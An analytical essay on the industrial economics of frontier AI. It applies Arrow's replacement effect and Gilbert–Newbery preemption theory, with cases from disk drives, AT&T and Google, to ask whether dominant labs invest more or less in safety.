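# Incumbent dominance in frontier AI and the incentives for safety investment

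## Incumbents, entrants and safety spending: the terms and the market

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, including when a leading firm innovates, outspends its rivals, keeps them out or cooperates with them. A handful of companies now lead frontier AI, the training of models at or near the best capability available, and few others can match their spending. Economists have long argued over whether dominant firms help or hurt customers and technical progress. Frontier AI could also do serious harm to people who never bought it, which raises the question of whether the dominance of a few rich firms makes it safer or more dangerous.

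Incumbent dominance could make frontier AI safer because a firm with large profits can pay for testing, can delay a model that may be unsafe for a few months without going bankrupt, and has a valuable business to lose if the model does harm. A small group of firms is also easier for a regulator to watch.

Incumbent dominance may make frontier AI more dangerous because rich firms can race too, and for bigger prizes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few unrestrained companies competing for market share and investment will produce the worst results. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that companies can profit from that spending only by outpacing their competitors.

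Both cases rest on two weak assumptions: that the leading firms are rich and entrenched, and that safety is a single thing a firm buys more or less of.

### The basic terms

An incumbent is a firm that has profits or the lead in a market and could lose them to a newcomer, such as Google in web search. An entrant is a firm that has no position in a market but might gain one. OpenAI became an entrant in advertising in February 2026, when it began to show ads in its chatbot, ChatGPT (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

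Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing so many customers that the higher price becomes unprofitable. A lab has market power if a business that has built its software around the lab's model would rather pay 10% more than switch. This matters for safety because a firm with market power can pass the cost of a slower, more careful release on to its customers, which it would otherwise have to absorb.

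AI labs seem to have less of this power than their size suggests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its share prospectus that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of data that models process (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). Customers who pay by use can often leave faster than those with long subscriptions.

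An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on people outside the firm, so the firm has no financial reason to count it. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a month of tests. Skipping them raises the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, and the disaster would cost $10 trillion, including the lab's entire value. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab bears only $0.5 billion of it, so it still comes out $0.5 billion ahead. The other $9.5 billion of expected damage is a hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one lab's speed that falls on others.

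Courts and governments can make a firm bear some of its external costs. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. The charge cut the quarter's operating income from $22.9 billion to $13 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Liability is a real deterrent to harms of that size, but a much weaker one to a $10 trillion disaster, because no company could pay for the damage.

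In a Nash equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two labs can each either test a new model for three months or release it immediately. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If neither tests, accidents reduce profits and each earns $8 billion. If only one tests, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $12 billion. Each lab therefore earns more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does (12 against 10, or 8 against 5), so in the Nash equilibrium both release immediately and earn $8 billion each. This is an example of racing, in which firms develop faster than they would jointly choose because each fears losing to the others.

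This result depends on the payoffs, though. If a lab that rushed while its rival tested earned $9 billion instead of $12 billion, perhaps because customers distrust an untested model, it would do better by testing too, and both labs testing would be a Nash equilibrium. Both labs rushing would still be an equilibrium as well, because a lab whose rival rushes earns $8 billion by rushing and $5 billion by testing. Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

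Anthropic's behavior fits either version of the game. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own and will do the rest only if the whole industry does. A lab would take that position if going slow alone were always a losing move, or if it were willing to go slow but doubted that its rivals would.

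### Three kinds of safety spending

Safety spending is money, staff or computing power that a firm uses to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. A firm's reasons for this spending depend on who benefits.

Reliability work, such as stopping a coding agent from deleting a customer's files, makes a product dependable for the people who buy it. Customers pay for that, so if $100 million of such work brings in $150 million of extra profit, a lab will do it even if it has no concern for the public. Competition can add to this incentive, since customers leave unreliable products for a rival's.

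Catastrophe prevention lowers the chance of harm that would fall on everyone, whether or not they are customers. It includes guarding a powerful model against theft and withholding a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. In the example above, the lab bears one twentieth of the damage from a disaster. If spending $100 million on prevention removes $1 billion of expected damage, the lab's share of the benefit is $50 million, so profit alone gives it no reason to spend the money.

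Shared research produces findings that any firm can use, such as a published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its operators. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of five labs. It is worth $150 million to them together, but no lab would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to fund it. A single company that owned all five would fund it. Concentration therefore has an advantage for shared research that it lacks for reliability work.

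A single project can fall into more than one of these categories. Amazon (2026) previewed Strands Box, a tool that lets developers set rules for what an AI agent may do and access. This is reliability work for Amazon's cloud customers, but it is also open source, so competitors can use it for free. The distinction still matters a good deal when someone cites a rich firm's large safety budget as evidence that the firm is careful, because a lab could double its reliability budget without changing the risk of catastrophe.

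### The leading firms in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet's subsidiary Google offer the most capable public models. Karpf judges that Anthropic is winning the race, and Landymore writes that it has cornered the corporate market with its coding tools. Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, only in October 2026.

Microsoft and Amazon matter mainly as suppliers of capital and computing power, although Microsoft also develops its own models. In its *FY27 Q1* earnings release, Microsoft adjusts its profits for its investments in OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. 정 (2026) reported in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* that Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so Google competes with a company its parent partly owns.

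A second tier is close behind. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models to businesses, offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside SpaceXAI's Grok and Chinese models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Jassy has an interest in that outcome, since Amazon earns money from customers who mix models. If he is right, a few firms will dominate frontier AI in the sense that few others can afford to build it, but none will be able to dictate prices.

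Four of the six companies fund AI out of older businesses. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. Their capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, has grown sharply. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), though that total also covers robots and satellites. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion this year and $300 billion next year (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Microsoft's 2026 figure is about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

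OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them and depend on outside investors. Both are preparing to go public. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but the company "remains far off from profitability", according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes a further $2.6 billion of share-based pay.

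The table gives results in billions of dollars for the quarter ending September 30, 2026. Free cash flow is the cash from a firm's operations minus its capital spending.

| Firm | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 201.9 | +28.1 | 75.9 | −42.4 (over 12 months) | Amazon; 鲍 |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | +40.6 | 51.4 | −9.1 | Gerut |
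| Microsoft | 92.3 | +45.9 | 45.2 | positive (forecast for the fiscal year) | Microsoft; Herrera |
| Meta | 64.6 | +13.0 | 34.9 | −2.1 | Gerut |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | – | – | Nolan |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) | – | – | 金融界 |

Anthropic is roughly breaking even, while OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million includes pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those items, Nolan reports, its operating margin was 15%, compared with OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109%. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, and it blames the reversal mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

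### How well "cash-rich incumbent" fits

Alphabet no longer has more cash than it can use, though both people who worry about Big Tech and people who put their hopes in it tend to picture such companies that way. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending in the third quarter came to 121% of the cash from its operations, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. It had already raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June. Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to −$2.1 billion in a year. *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a filing in which Meta said it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Of the four companies, only Microsoft still seems to have more cash than it can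 use.

These firms are not poor, however. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter. It can report a profit while its cash flow is negative because it pays for a data center upfront, but accountants spread the cost over the years of its use. Alphabet's shortage of cash is a choice, since it could return to positive cash flow within a few months by building less. A safety team would also cost very little next to $51.4 billion of construction, so a lack of money is a poor explanation if such a firm skimps on safety.

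Anthropic is a young firm, with revenue of only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but it now has a leading position. At the end of September it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Very little of this came from profits. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still holds $131 billion. Those investors expect a return, so the cash does not give Anthropic the freedom that decades of search profits gave Google.

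OpenAI fits the label worst, since it has a famous product and very large losses. Labs in that position are vulnerable if investors lose confidence. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. The big four's older businesses would then matter more than anyone's technical lead.

The word "incumbent", like "cash-rich", needs care, because a firm is an incumbent only in a particular market. Alphabet is one in search, which brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter. In AI assistants it started as an entrant behind ChatGPT, but 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026) reports a billion users for its Gemini app, so it is hardly a newcomer there now. The two markets may also conflict. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that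 AI is taking business from search. The evidence is mixed, since Alphabet also reports the fastest growth in search queries for five years.

Meta is an incumbent in advertising and a recent entrant in frontier AI. OpenAI leads in consumer chatbots but is still catching up with Anthropic in sales to companies, and its advertising business is tiny beside Google's and Meta's. Anyone using a theory of incumbent behavior to predict what these firms will do therefore has to specify the market first.

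Three kinds of behavior need predicting: safety spending, openness and racing. Safety spending needs separate predictions for reliability work, catastrophe prevention and shared research. Openness means how much a firm publishes about its models and findings, and whether it releases open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model. The three behaviors need not move together. A leader with secure profits might spend heavily on reliability, publish almost nothing and still rush its next model out.

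## The replacement effect: why a profitable leader may move slowly

A firm that already earns money in a market gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the new product partly replaces profits the firm was earning anyway. Economists call this the replacement effect. If it is strong in frontier AI, a company like Google has less reason to race than a startup does, which gives the public some extra time before new systems arrive.

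The argument comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect, according to *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation.

### Arrow's argument

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compares the reward for the same invention, a cheaper way to make a product, in two industries. In one, many firms compete, and an inventor licenses the new method to them for a royalty. In the other, a monopolist makes the product and does its own inventing. The argument has four premises:

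1. The inventor collects the invention's commercial value, and nobody copies it for free.
2. Firms in the competitive industry sell at cost, so they have no profits for the invention to replace.
3. The monopolist does have such profits, and it loses them when it switches to the new method.
4. Nobody except the monopolist can invent anything for the monopolist's market.

Suppose an incumbent earns 60 a year and would earn 100 with a new product, a gain of 40. A newcomer starts from nothing, so it gains the full 100 if its innovation is drastic, meaning so much better that the old product no longer limits its price. The difference between their gains is the 60 the incumbent already earns. If developing the product costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the newcomer goes ahead and the incumbent doesn't.

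The monopolist also gains less when the innovation is not drastic. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, an invention cuts that to $8, and customers buy 20 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The monopolist's best price falls from $15 to $14, and its profit rises from $25 to $36, a gain of $11. In the competitive industry, customers buy 10 units at $10, and the inventor can charge a $2 royalty on each, earning $20. The monopolist gains less because it saves the $2 on fewer units.

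Arrow also proves that the difference between the two gains never exceeds the old profit, so the replacement effect is relatively small when the new profit is much larger. If the new product would earn 1,000 instead of 100, the incumbent gains 940 and the newcomer 1,000, so the incumbent's incentive is only 6% weaker. A company that expects AI to be worth many times its present business therefore has little reason to hold back to protect its current profit.

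The result depends most on the fourth premise, that the incumbent faces no threat of entry. Suppose a newcomer will launch a drastic innovation unless the incumbent does so first. The incumbent will then lose the old 60 either way, so it gains the full 100 by innovating, just like the newcomer. Arrow was aware of this, and he classed a temporary monopoly that newcomers can challenge as closer to competition than to monopoly. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the threat can even give the incumbent the stronger incentive. *Intellectual Property Rights in a Quality-Ladder Model with Persistent Leadership* (Kiedaisch, 2015) presents a model in which free entry leads incumbents to do all the research.

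### Slower release without safer models

Arrow's argument is about whether a firm innovates, but it also applies to when. In the first example, each month of delay costs the newcomer about 8.3 in lost profit but the incumbent only 3.3, because the incumbent keeps earning from its old product. If a month of extra testing would save either firm 5 in lawsuits and lost customers, the incumbent would do the testing and the newcomer would launch without it.

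The replacement effect therefore predicts that a protected incumbent will release new products later, race less, and take more care of its existing business, for instance by not offering a new product to customers who pay for the old one.

The replacement effect gives the incumbent no particular reason to fund safety research, however. Preventing catastrophes still mostly benefits outsiders, and shared research still mostly benefits competitors. Reliability work on the new product is worth less to the incumbent than to the newcomer, because the incumbent gains less if the product succeeds. If such work raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, it is worth 10 to the newcomer and 4 to the incumbent.

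Delaying a release is different from investing in safety, though the two are easy to confuse because careful firms often do both. A firm can postpone a release without assigning anyone to study the model, or hire more testers and still release on schedule. An unreleased model can still be stolen, or cause harm through the company's own use of it. The replacement effect also becomes a weaker reason to delay as soon as a rival launches. A firm that hasn't used the delay to study its model then has to rush out a product it doesn't understand well.

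Large firms can also be slow for other reasons, and what ends a delay is a clue to its cause. Organizational inertia, such as layers of approval, shouldn't disappear quickly when a competitor appears. Fear for the firm's reputation should ease as testing makes the product more dependable, so this fear gives the firm a reason to fund reliability work. Testing doesn't ease the replacement problem, because a better chatbot draws even more people away from the old product. Caution about harm to the public should end when the model becomes safer, or when rivals have released something equally risky and holding back no longer protects anyone.

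### Measured delay in disk drives

The best measurement of the effect comes from hard disk drives, an industry in which newcomers repeatedly displaced established manufacturers. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers, using annual trade reports on the world's manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. An earlier version, Igami (2013), describes the method in detail. Across several changes of drive size, only about half of the incumbents adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

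Dates alone can't show why the incumbents were late. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched from old drives to new ones, which determines how much of the profit from old drives a new drive replaces. Igami then built a model in which each firm decides every year whether to carry on, quit or adopt the new drive, while anticipating what its rivals will do. After finding the adoption costs that best explained the firms' real decisions, Igami used the model to simulate the industry's history with one incentive removed at a time.

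Igami removed the replacement effect by splitting each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. In the 2013 version, this cut the incumbents' lag by about half. In the published version, replacement explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants. Removing the incentive to enter before rivals made the lag 59% larger.

The disk-drive industry was open to newcomers, so these results show that the effect doesn't depend entirely on Arrow's fourth premise. The threat of entry pushed the incumbents to move faster, but not enough to overcome their reluctance.

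The results also count against inertia as the main cause. Igami estimates that adopting the new drive cost incumbents less than half of what it cost entrants. The entrants' figure includes the expense of setting up a business, though, so entrants may still have been better at the engineering itself. These results rely on a simplified model that assumes, for example, that firms correctly foresee demand. The share due to replacement could be quite different in another industry, but the estimates strongly suggest that the effect matters in practice.

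### AT&T and the answering machine

AT&T, which once had a monopoly on American telephone service, came much closer to Arrow's protected incumbent. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its research arm, Bell Labs, had a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, writes that AT&T soon ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic storage. The work stayed hidden until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook some sixty years later.

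Clark also found company memos that explain the order. Managers believed that people would make fewer calls if they knew someone could record their conversations. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* repeats a claim that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from a company that had failed to sell its own recorder and had an obvious motive to blame AT&T. Bell Labs tried out an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T did not offer one to customers for another 17 years.

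AT&T could wait that long because its customers had no alternative. For years, the company and its federal regulator forbade people to use other manufacturers' answering machines, according to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*. This account is somewhat milder than Wu's because it adds that Bell Labs eventually found a small market for its tape recorders.

AT&T's executives said that recording would destroy callers' sense of privacy. The concern was reasonable, but it also suited the company, which wanted people to keep using the telephone. The ban may have protected some callers for a while. But halting the research did not help anyone learn how to record calls acceptably, and magnetic tape eventually reached America anyway, mainly from Germany.

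The same monopoly paid for much research with no obvious benefit to its shareholders, including work in quantum physics, and Bell Labs won seven Nobel Prizes. Wu explains this partly as a bargain with the government, which let AT&T keep its monopoly and set its prices while the company supported basic science. A dominant firm may well fund research that benefits everyone, but AT&T's reasons had nothing to do with the replacement effect. A dominant AI lab might fund safety research in the same way only if some bargain gave it a reason to.

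### The chatbots of 2022

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google researchers built one called Meena in 2020 and wanted to add it to its voice assistant. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* reports that executives refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Two researchers who had pushed for a release, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, quit after management stalled, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In 2022 Google let the public try Meena's successor, LaMDA, but only in an app that confined it to a few set scenarios.

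In its search antitrust case against Google, the US Department of Justice later argued that the company had held back generative AI to protect its monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). Grant and Metz noted at the time that chatbots were poorly suited to showing advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue.

Google said it moved slowly out of caution and concern for its reputation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees in December 2022 that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in the company's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. In April 2026 Pichai added that the internal version of LaMDA had been much more toxic than the public one, and that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher standard for release (PPC Land). An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives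 (2023) raised the possibility that Google was slow because of "inertia and bloat".

Google then reversed itself. Fortune (2023) reported that Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. In March 2023, Google began to open Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public. The turnaround took less than four months. The Justice Department treated this speed as evidence that Google had been holding back. The speed also makes inertia look like a weak explanation for the earlier delay, at least for the engineering.

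Google's speed fits the replacement effect, because search profits were at risk once a rival had launched, whether or not Google joined in. But it fits Google's explanation almost as well. Millions of people had happily used ChatGPT despite its errors, so an imperfect chatbot now posed less danger to Google's reputation. Anyone at Google who worried about public harm could also reason that any harm had already begun.

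Microsoft is a better test. It is about as large as Google, and its chatbot Tay produced racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016, so inertia and fear for its reputation should have slowed Microsoft as well. But Microsoft had only a small share of web search to lose, and it added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. One comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Google's search profits were part of the reason for its delay.

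But the replacement effect can't explain why Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. Anthropic had no existing product for Claude to replace, so in the worked example it stood to gain the full 100 from a release.

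The rival explanation is that company leaders believed a release would speed up a dangerous race. This account calls for caution because Anthropic gave it after ChatGPT's success, when the company had a reason to justify its delay. Anthropic was also barely a year old and may have lacked the staff to run a public service. But if concern about danger was enough to delay a firm with no existing profits to protect, it could have delayed Google too. The replacement effect probably played some part in Google's case, but nobody has measured how large that part was. Igami did measure the effect for disk drives.

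### Release dates since ChatGPT

Google was slower to change search than to launch a separate chatbot, but it no longer releases its models late. It added AI Overviews, machine-written summaries in its search results, in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT appeared and more than a year after Bard. But it launched its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 and made it the default for AI Overviews worldwide about two months later, in January 2026. A company trying to shield its old business from AI would probably not have moved that quickly.

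The threat of entry is the most likely reason for the change. ChatGPT put Google's search profits at risk, and waiting could no longer protect them. Google may also have found that it had less to lose than it feared. Gilbert points out that Arrow's conclusions do not apply directly to new products, because a firm can sell the old and new products side by side. If the incumbent in the first example could keep 30 of its old 60 while earning 100 from the new product, it would gain 70 instead of 40. Google's search revenue has kept growing, even with AI summaries in the results.

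Meta also makes its money from advertising, and it was late to the frontier. The replacement effect is a poor explanation for this, because a chatbot does not obviously replace Facebook or Instagram, and Meta spends too heavily on data centers and chips to be moving slowly on purpose. It was late because its models were behind. OpenAI, which has no older business to protect, shelved a model in September 2026 after it fell short in safety tests. Six companies are too few for a statistical test, but among them, those with advertising or search profits no longer tend to release later.

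OpenAI and Anthropic now sell products that their own new products could replace. This is unlikely to slow them much while rivals are close behind. Many of Anthropic's customers could switch to a competitor's better model, so holding back its own next model would not protect its revenue. AT&T could safely withhold a finished invention because its customers were not allowed to connect another company's version.

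## Preemption: why a leader may outspend or buy its challengers

An incumbent without AT&T's protection should compare owning an innovation with competing against it, because a newcomer may launch the new product anyway. Compared this way, the innovation is often worth more to the incumbent than to the newcomer, so the incumbent may pay more to get it. Economists use the term preemption for investing or buying early so that a rival does not get the innovation first. This motive gives a leader a reason to hurry, the reverse of what the replacement effect predicts.

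### Gilbert and Newbery's auction

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the argument in 1982 in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, which treats research as an auction. A monopolist and a potential entrant each bid the most they would spend to develop a new product, and the higher bidder gets the patent.

Suppose the incumbent will earn 100 if it gets the patent, because it keeps the whole market. If the entrant gets it, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 25 and the entrant 45. The entrant will bid up to 45, since it earns nothing without the patent, while the incumbent will bid up to 75, the difference between 100 and 25. The incumbent therefore wins by bidding just over 45, which leaves it with about 55 instead of 25.

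The incumbent will bid more for the patent than the challenger whenever a monopoly earns more than the two firms would earn together as competitors. In this example, the monopoly earns 100, while the competitors would earn 25 and 45, or 70 in total. The two firms would lose the other 30 by undercutting each other, and the incumbent protects that profit by remaining the only seller. If the new product would add little to its sales, the incumbent can buy the patent and leave it unused.

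The incumbent's advantage shrinks as the innovation gets better, because a better product raises the winner's profit and lowers the loser's. When the innovation is drastic, the entrant would take the whole market if it won, just as the incumbent would, so both firms would pay the same for it.

| Innovation | Incumbent earns if it wins | Incumbent earns if it loses | Entrant earns if it wins | Incumbent pays up to | Entrant pays up to |
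|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 100 | 25 | 45 | 75 | 45 |
| Large | 100 | 5 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Drastic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The result is fragile in several ways. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) shows that the incumbent can lose if selling two products side by side raises its costs. If those costs cut its profit from 100 to 65, it will bid only 40 and the entrant wins. This happens only if the products are so different that shelving one would lose the incumbent many sales.

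The auction also has only one invention for sale. If two separate inventions would each let the entrant in, the incumbent has to buy both to keep it out. At 45 apiece, they cost 90, which is more than the 75 the incumbent is protecting.

The preemption argument assumes a single incumbent. Suppose a market yields a profit of 36 to a single firm, 16 each to two firms and 9 each to three, as it does in a standard model of firms with equal costs. A monopolist loses 20 when a second firm enters, while the second firm gains 16, so the monopolist will pay more to prevent entry than the second firm will pay to enter. A third firm gains 9 by entering and costs each of the two existing firms 7, so neither would outbid it alone. Their combined loss of 14 is enough to justify keeping it out, but each would rather the other paid.

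### Reinganum's and Salant's objections

Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research spending buys only a chance of success. This uncertainty gives the incumbent a reason to go slowly, because it keeps its old profit until somebody succeeds.

Suppose that the old profit is 60, the innovation is drastic and worth 100, and each firm has a 50% chance of success this year. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. Success is then worth 75 on average to either firm: 100 if the rival fails and 50 if it doesn't. Failure is worth nothing to the challenger but 30 on average to the incumbent, which keeps its 60 if the rival fails too. Raising its own chance of success by ten percentage points is therefore worth 7.5 to the challenger and only 4.5 to the incumbent. If the rival were certain to succeed, both firms would gain the same amount.

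Reinganum proved that the challenger invests more when the innovation is drastic or nearly so. For smaller improvements, the incumbent can still invest more because it has more at stake, as Parra (2019) notes when comparing the two results in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*.

Gilbert and Newbery replied that the two models differ in timing as well as uncertainty. In theirs, the incumbent can commit to a level of spending before the challenger decides, while in Reinganum's both firms choose at the same time. Timing matters even when money reliably buys success. If both firms in the first example have to spend simultaneously, and the loser gets no refund, the incumbent wins about 70% of the time instead of always.

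Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, disputes the assumption that whoever wins the patent must keep it. If the entrant wins and then sells the patent to the incumbent, the two firms have 100 to share instead of the 70 they would earn by competing. If they split the extra 30 equally, the price of the patent is 60. Winning the race is therefore worth 60 to the entrant, which receives that price, and 60 to the incumbent, which avoids paying it. With equal stakes, the firm that is better at research wins. An incumbent that is worse at research has no reason to outspend the challenger, because it can buy the patent afterward. Customers face a monopoly whichever firm wins.

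Gilbert and Newbery answered this too. They wrote in 1984 that firms that can bargain over a finished patent can also bargain over the people and equipment that produce it, so the incumbent might still preempt by acquiring the better research team at the start. Either deal, for the patent or for the team, has to be cheap and legal. If a competition authority blocks it, the incumbent's best remaining option may be to outspend the challenger.

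So the 1982 result holds best for useful but not revolutionary improvements, in a market with one incumbent, few ways for challengers to enter, and research that more money reliably speeds up. If the incumbent can buy the challenger's work, it may spend less on research, but the challenger still disappears.

### Which case fits frontier AI

A new frontier model is rarely drastic, because older and rival models hold its price down. Even Anthropic, the market leader, has had to cut prices. On this criterion, Gilbert and Newbery's case fits better than Reinganum's. A system that could carry out AI research by itself might be an exception, since its owner could pull far ahead. The prospect of such a system would remove the leader's extra motivation but would hardly reduce competition, because each firm would be willing to bid nearly the full value of the market.

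Success in frontier AI is uncertain, though probably less so than in most research. Adding computing power and data has improved models fairly steadily for years, which brings the contest closer to an auction, where the highest bidder wins. Even so, Meta spent heavily and arrived late, and OpenAI had to shelve a model after its safety tests.

Uncertainty slows an incumbent only if it has profits worth prolonging. Google has such profits in search, but OpenAI is losing money, so by Reinganum's argument it has no reason to hold back. Parra also shows that a leader invests more as its patent nears expiry, because it has less profit left to lose. AI labs rely little on patents, but a lab whose model will be matched by rivals within months is in much the same position as a firm whose patent is about to expire.

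Whether rights can be transferred depends on the size of the challenger. Most of a lab's knowledge is in its code, its model weights and its employees. A rich company can license the code and weights and hire the employees, so Salant's argument applies well to startups. It applies poorly to OpenAI and Anthropic because they are now very expensive and competition authorities would be unlikely to let Google or Microsoft buy them.

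The preemption argument fits frontier AI worst on the number of incumbents. At least six large companies have a stake in frontier AI, and each would bear only a small part of the loss caused by a new entrant. Newcomers can also enter in many ways, including by building on open-weight models. Keeping them out is therefore probably a minor reason for the enormous sums these companies spend, since the companies have more to fear from each other.

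### Hurry, purchases and crowded-out safety work

When an incumbent does preempt a challenger, it bases its timetable on the challenger's. Developing a product early costs more, so the incumbent wants to finish just before the challenger could profitably do so. If a challenger will be ready in June, the incumbent aims for May, even if its own tests would take until August.

Preemption can also take resources away from safety work. Suppose an incumbent has a fixed amount of computing power this year, and using one more unit for speed raises its chance of getting the innovation by one percentage point. Without a challenger, that unit is worth 0.4, because the innovation would raise the firm's profit from 60 to 100. With a challenger, it is worth 0.75, because the firm's profit would fall to 25 if it failed to get the innovation. If using the same unit for reliability testing would save 0.5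 in lawsuits and lost customers, the presence of a challenger will lead the incumbent to move the unit from testing to speed.

The conflict disappears if the firm can rent more computing power at 0.45 a unit. Testing and speed are then both worth buying, and the challenger does not affect how much the firm tests. Whether speed crowds out testing therefore depends on what the lab is short of. Labs are more likely to be short of chips, experienced researchers or time before a launch than of money. When these run short, catastrophe prevention is most at risk of being cut because it adds the least to the lab's own profit.

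Buying a challenger removes the threat and lets the incumbent slow down again. Releases could then come later, which would hurt customers but allow more testing. That depends on whether the incumbent wants to stop the challenger's work or speed up its own.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Since 2024, large technology companies have often taken over a startup's people and technology without buying the startup. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the chatbot company Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license to Inflection's models. That August, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a license to the technology of Character.AI, another chatbot company, and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had quit Google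 because it had not released its chatbot.

In a larger deal in June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, without voting rights, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's own AI work. Scale prepared training data for other labs, so Meta was buying into a supplier rather than removing a challenger. Google and OpenAI, which had both been customers, cut back their business with Scale.

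A month later Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. In January 2026 Google made a smaller deal of the same kind with Hume AI, which develops emotionally expressive voice systems.

The closest match to Gilbert and Newbery's account is in the chip industry. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. In December 2025 it reportedly agreed to pay about $20 billion to license the designs of Groq, a challenger with a different kind of chip, and it hired Groq's founder.

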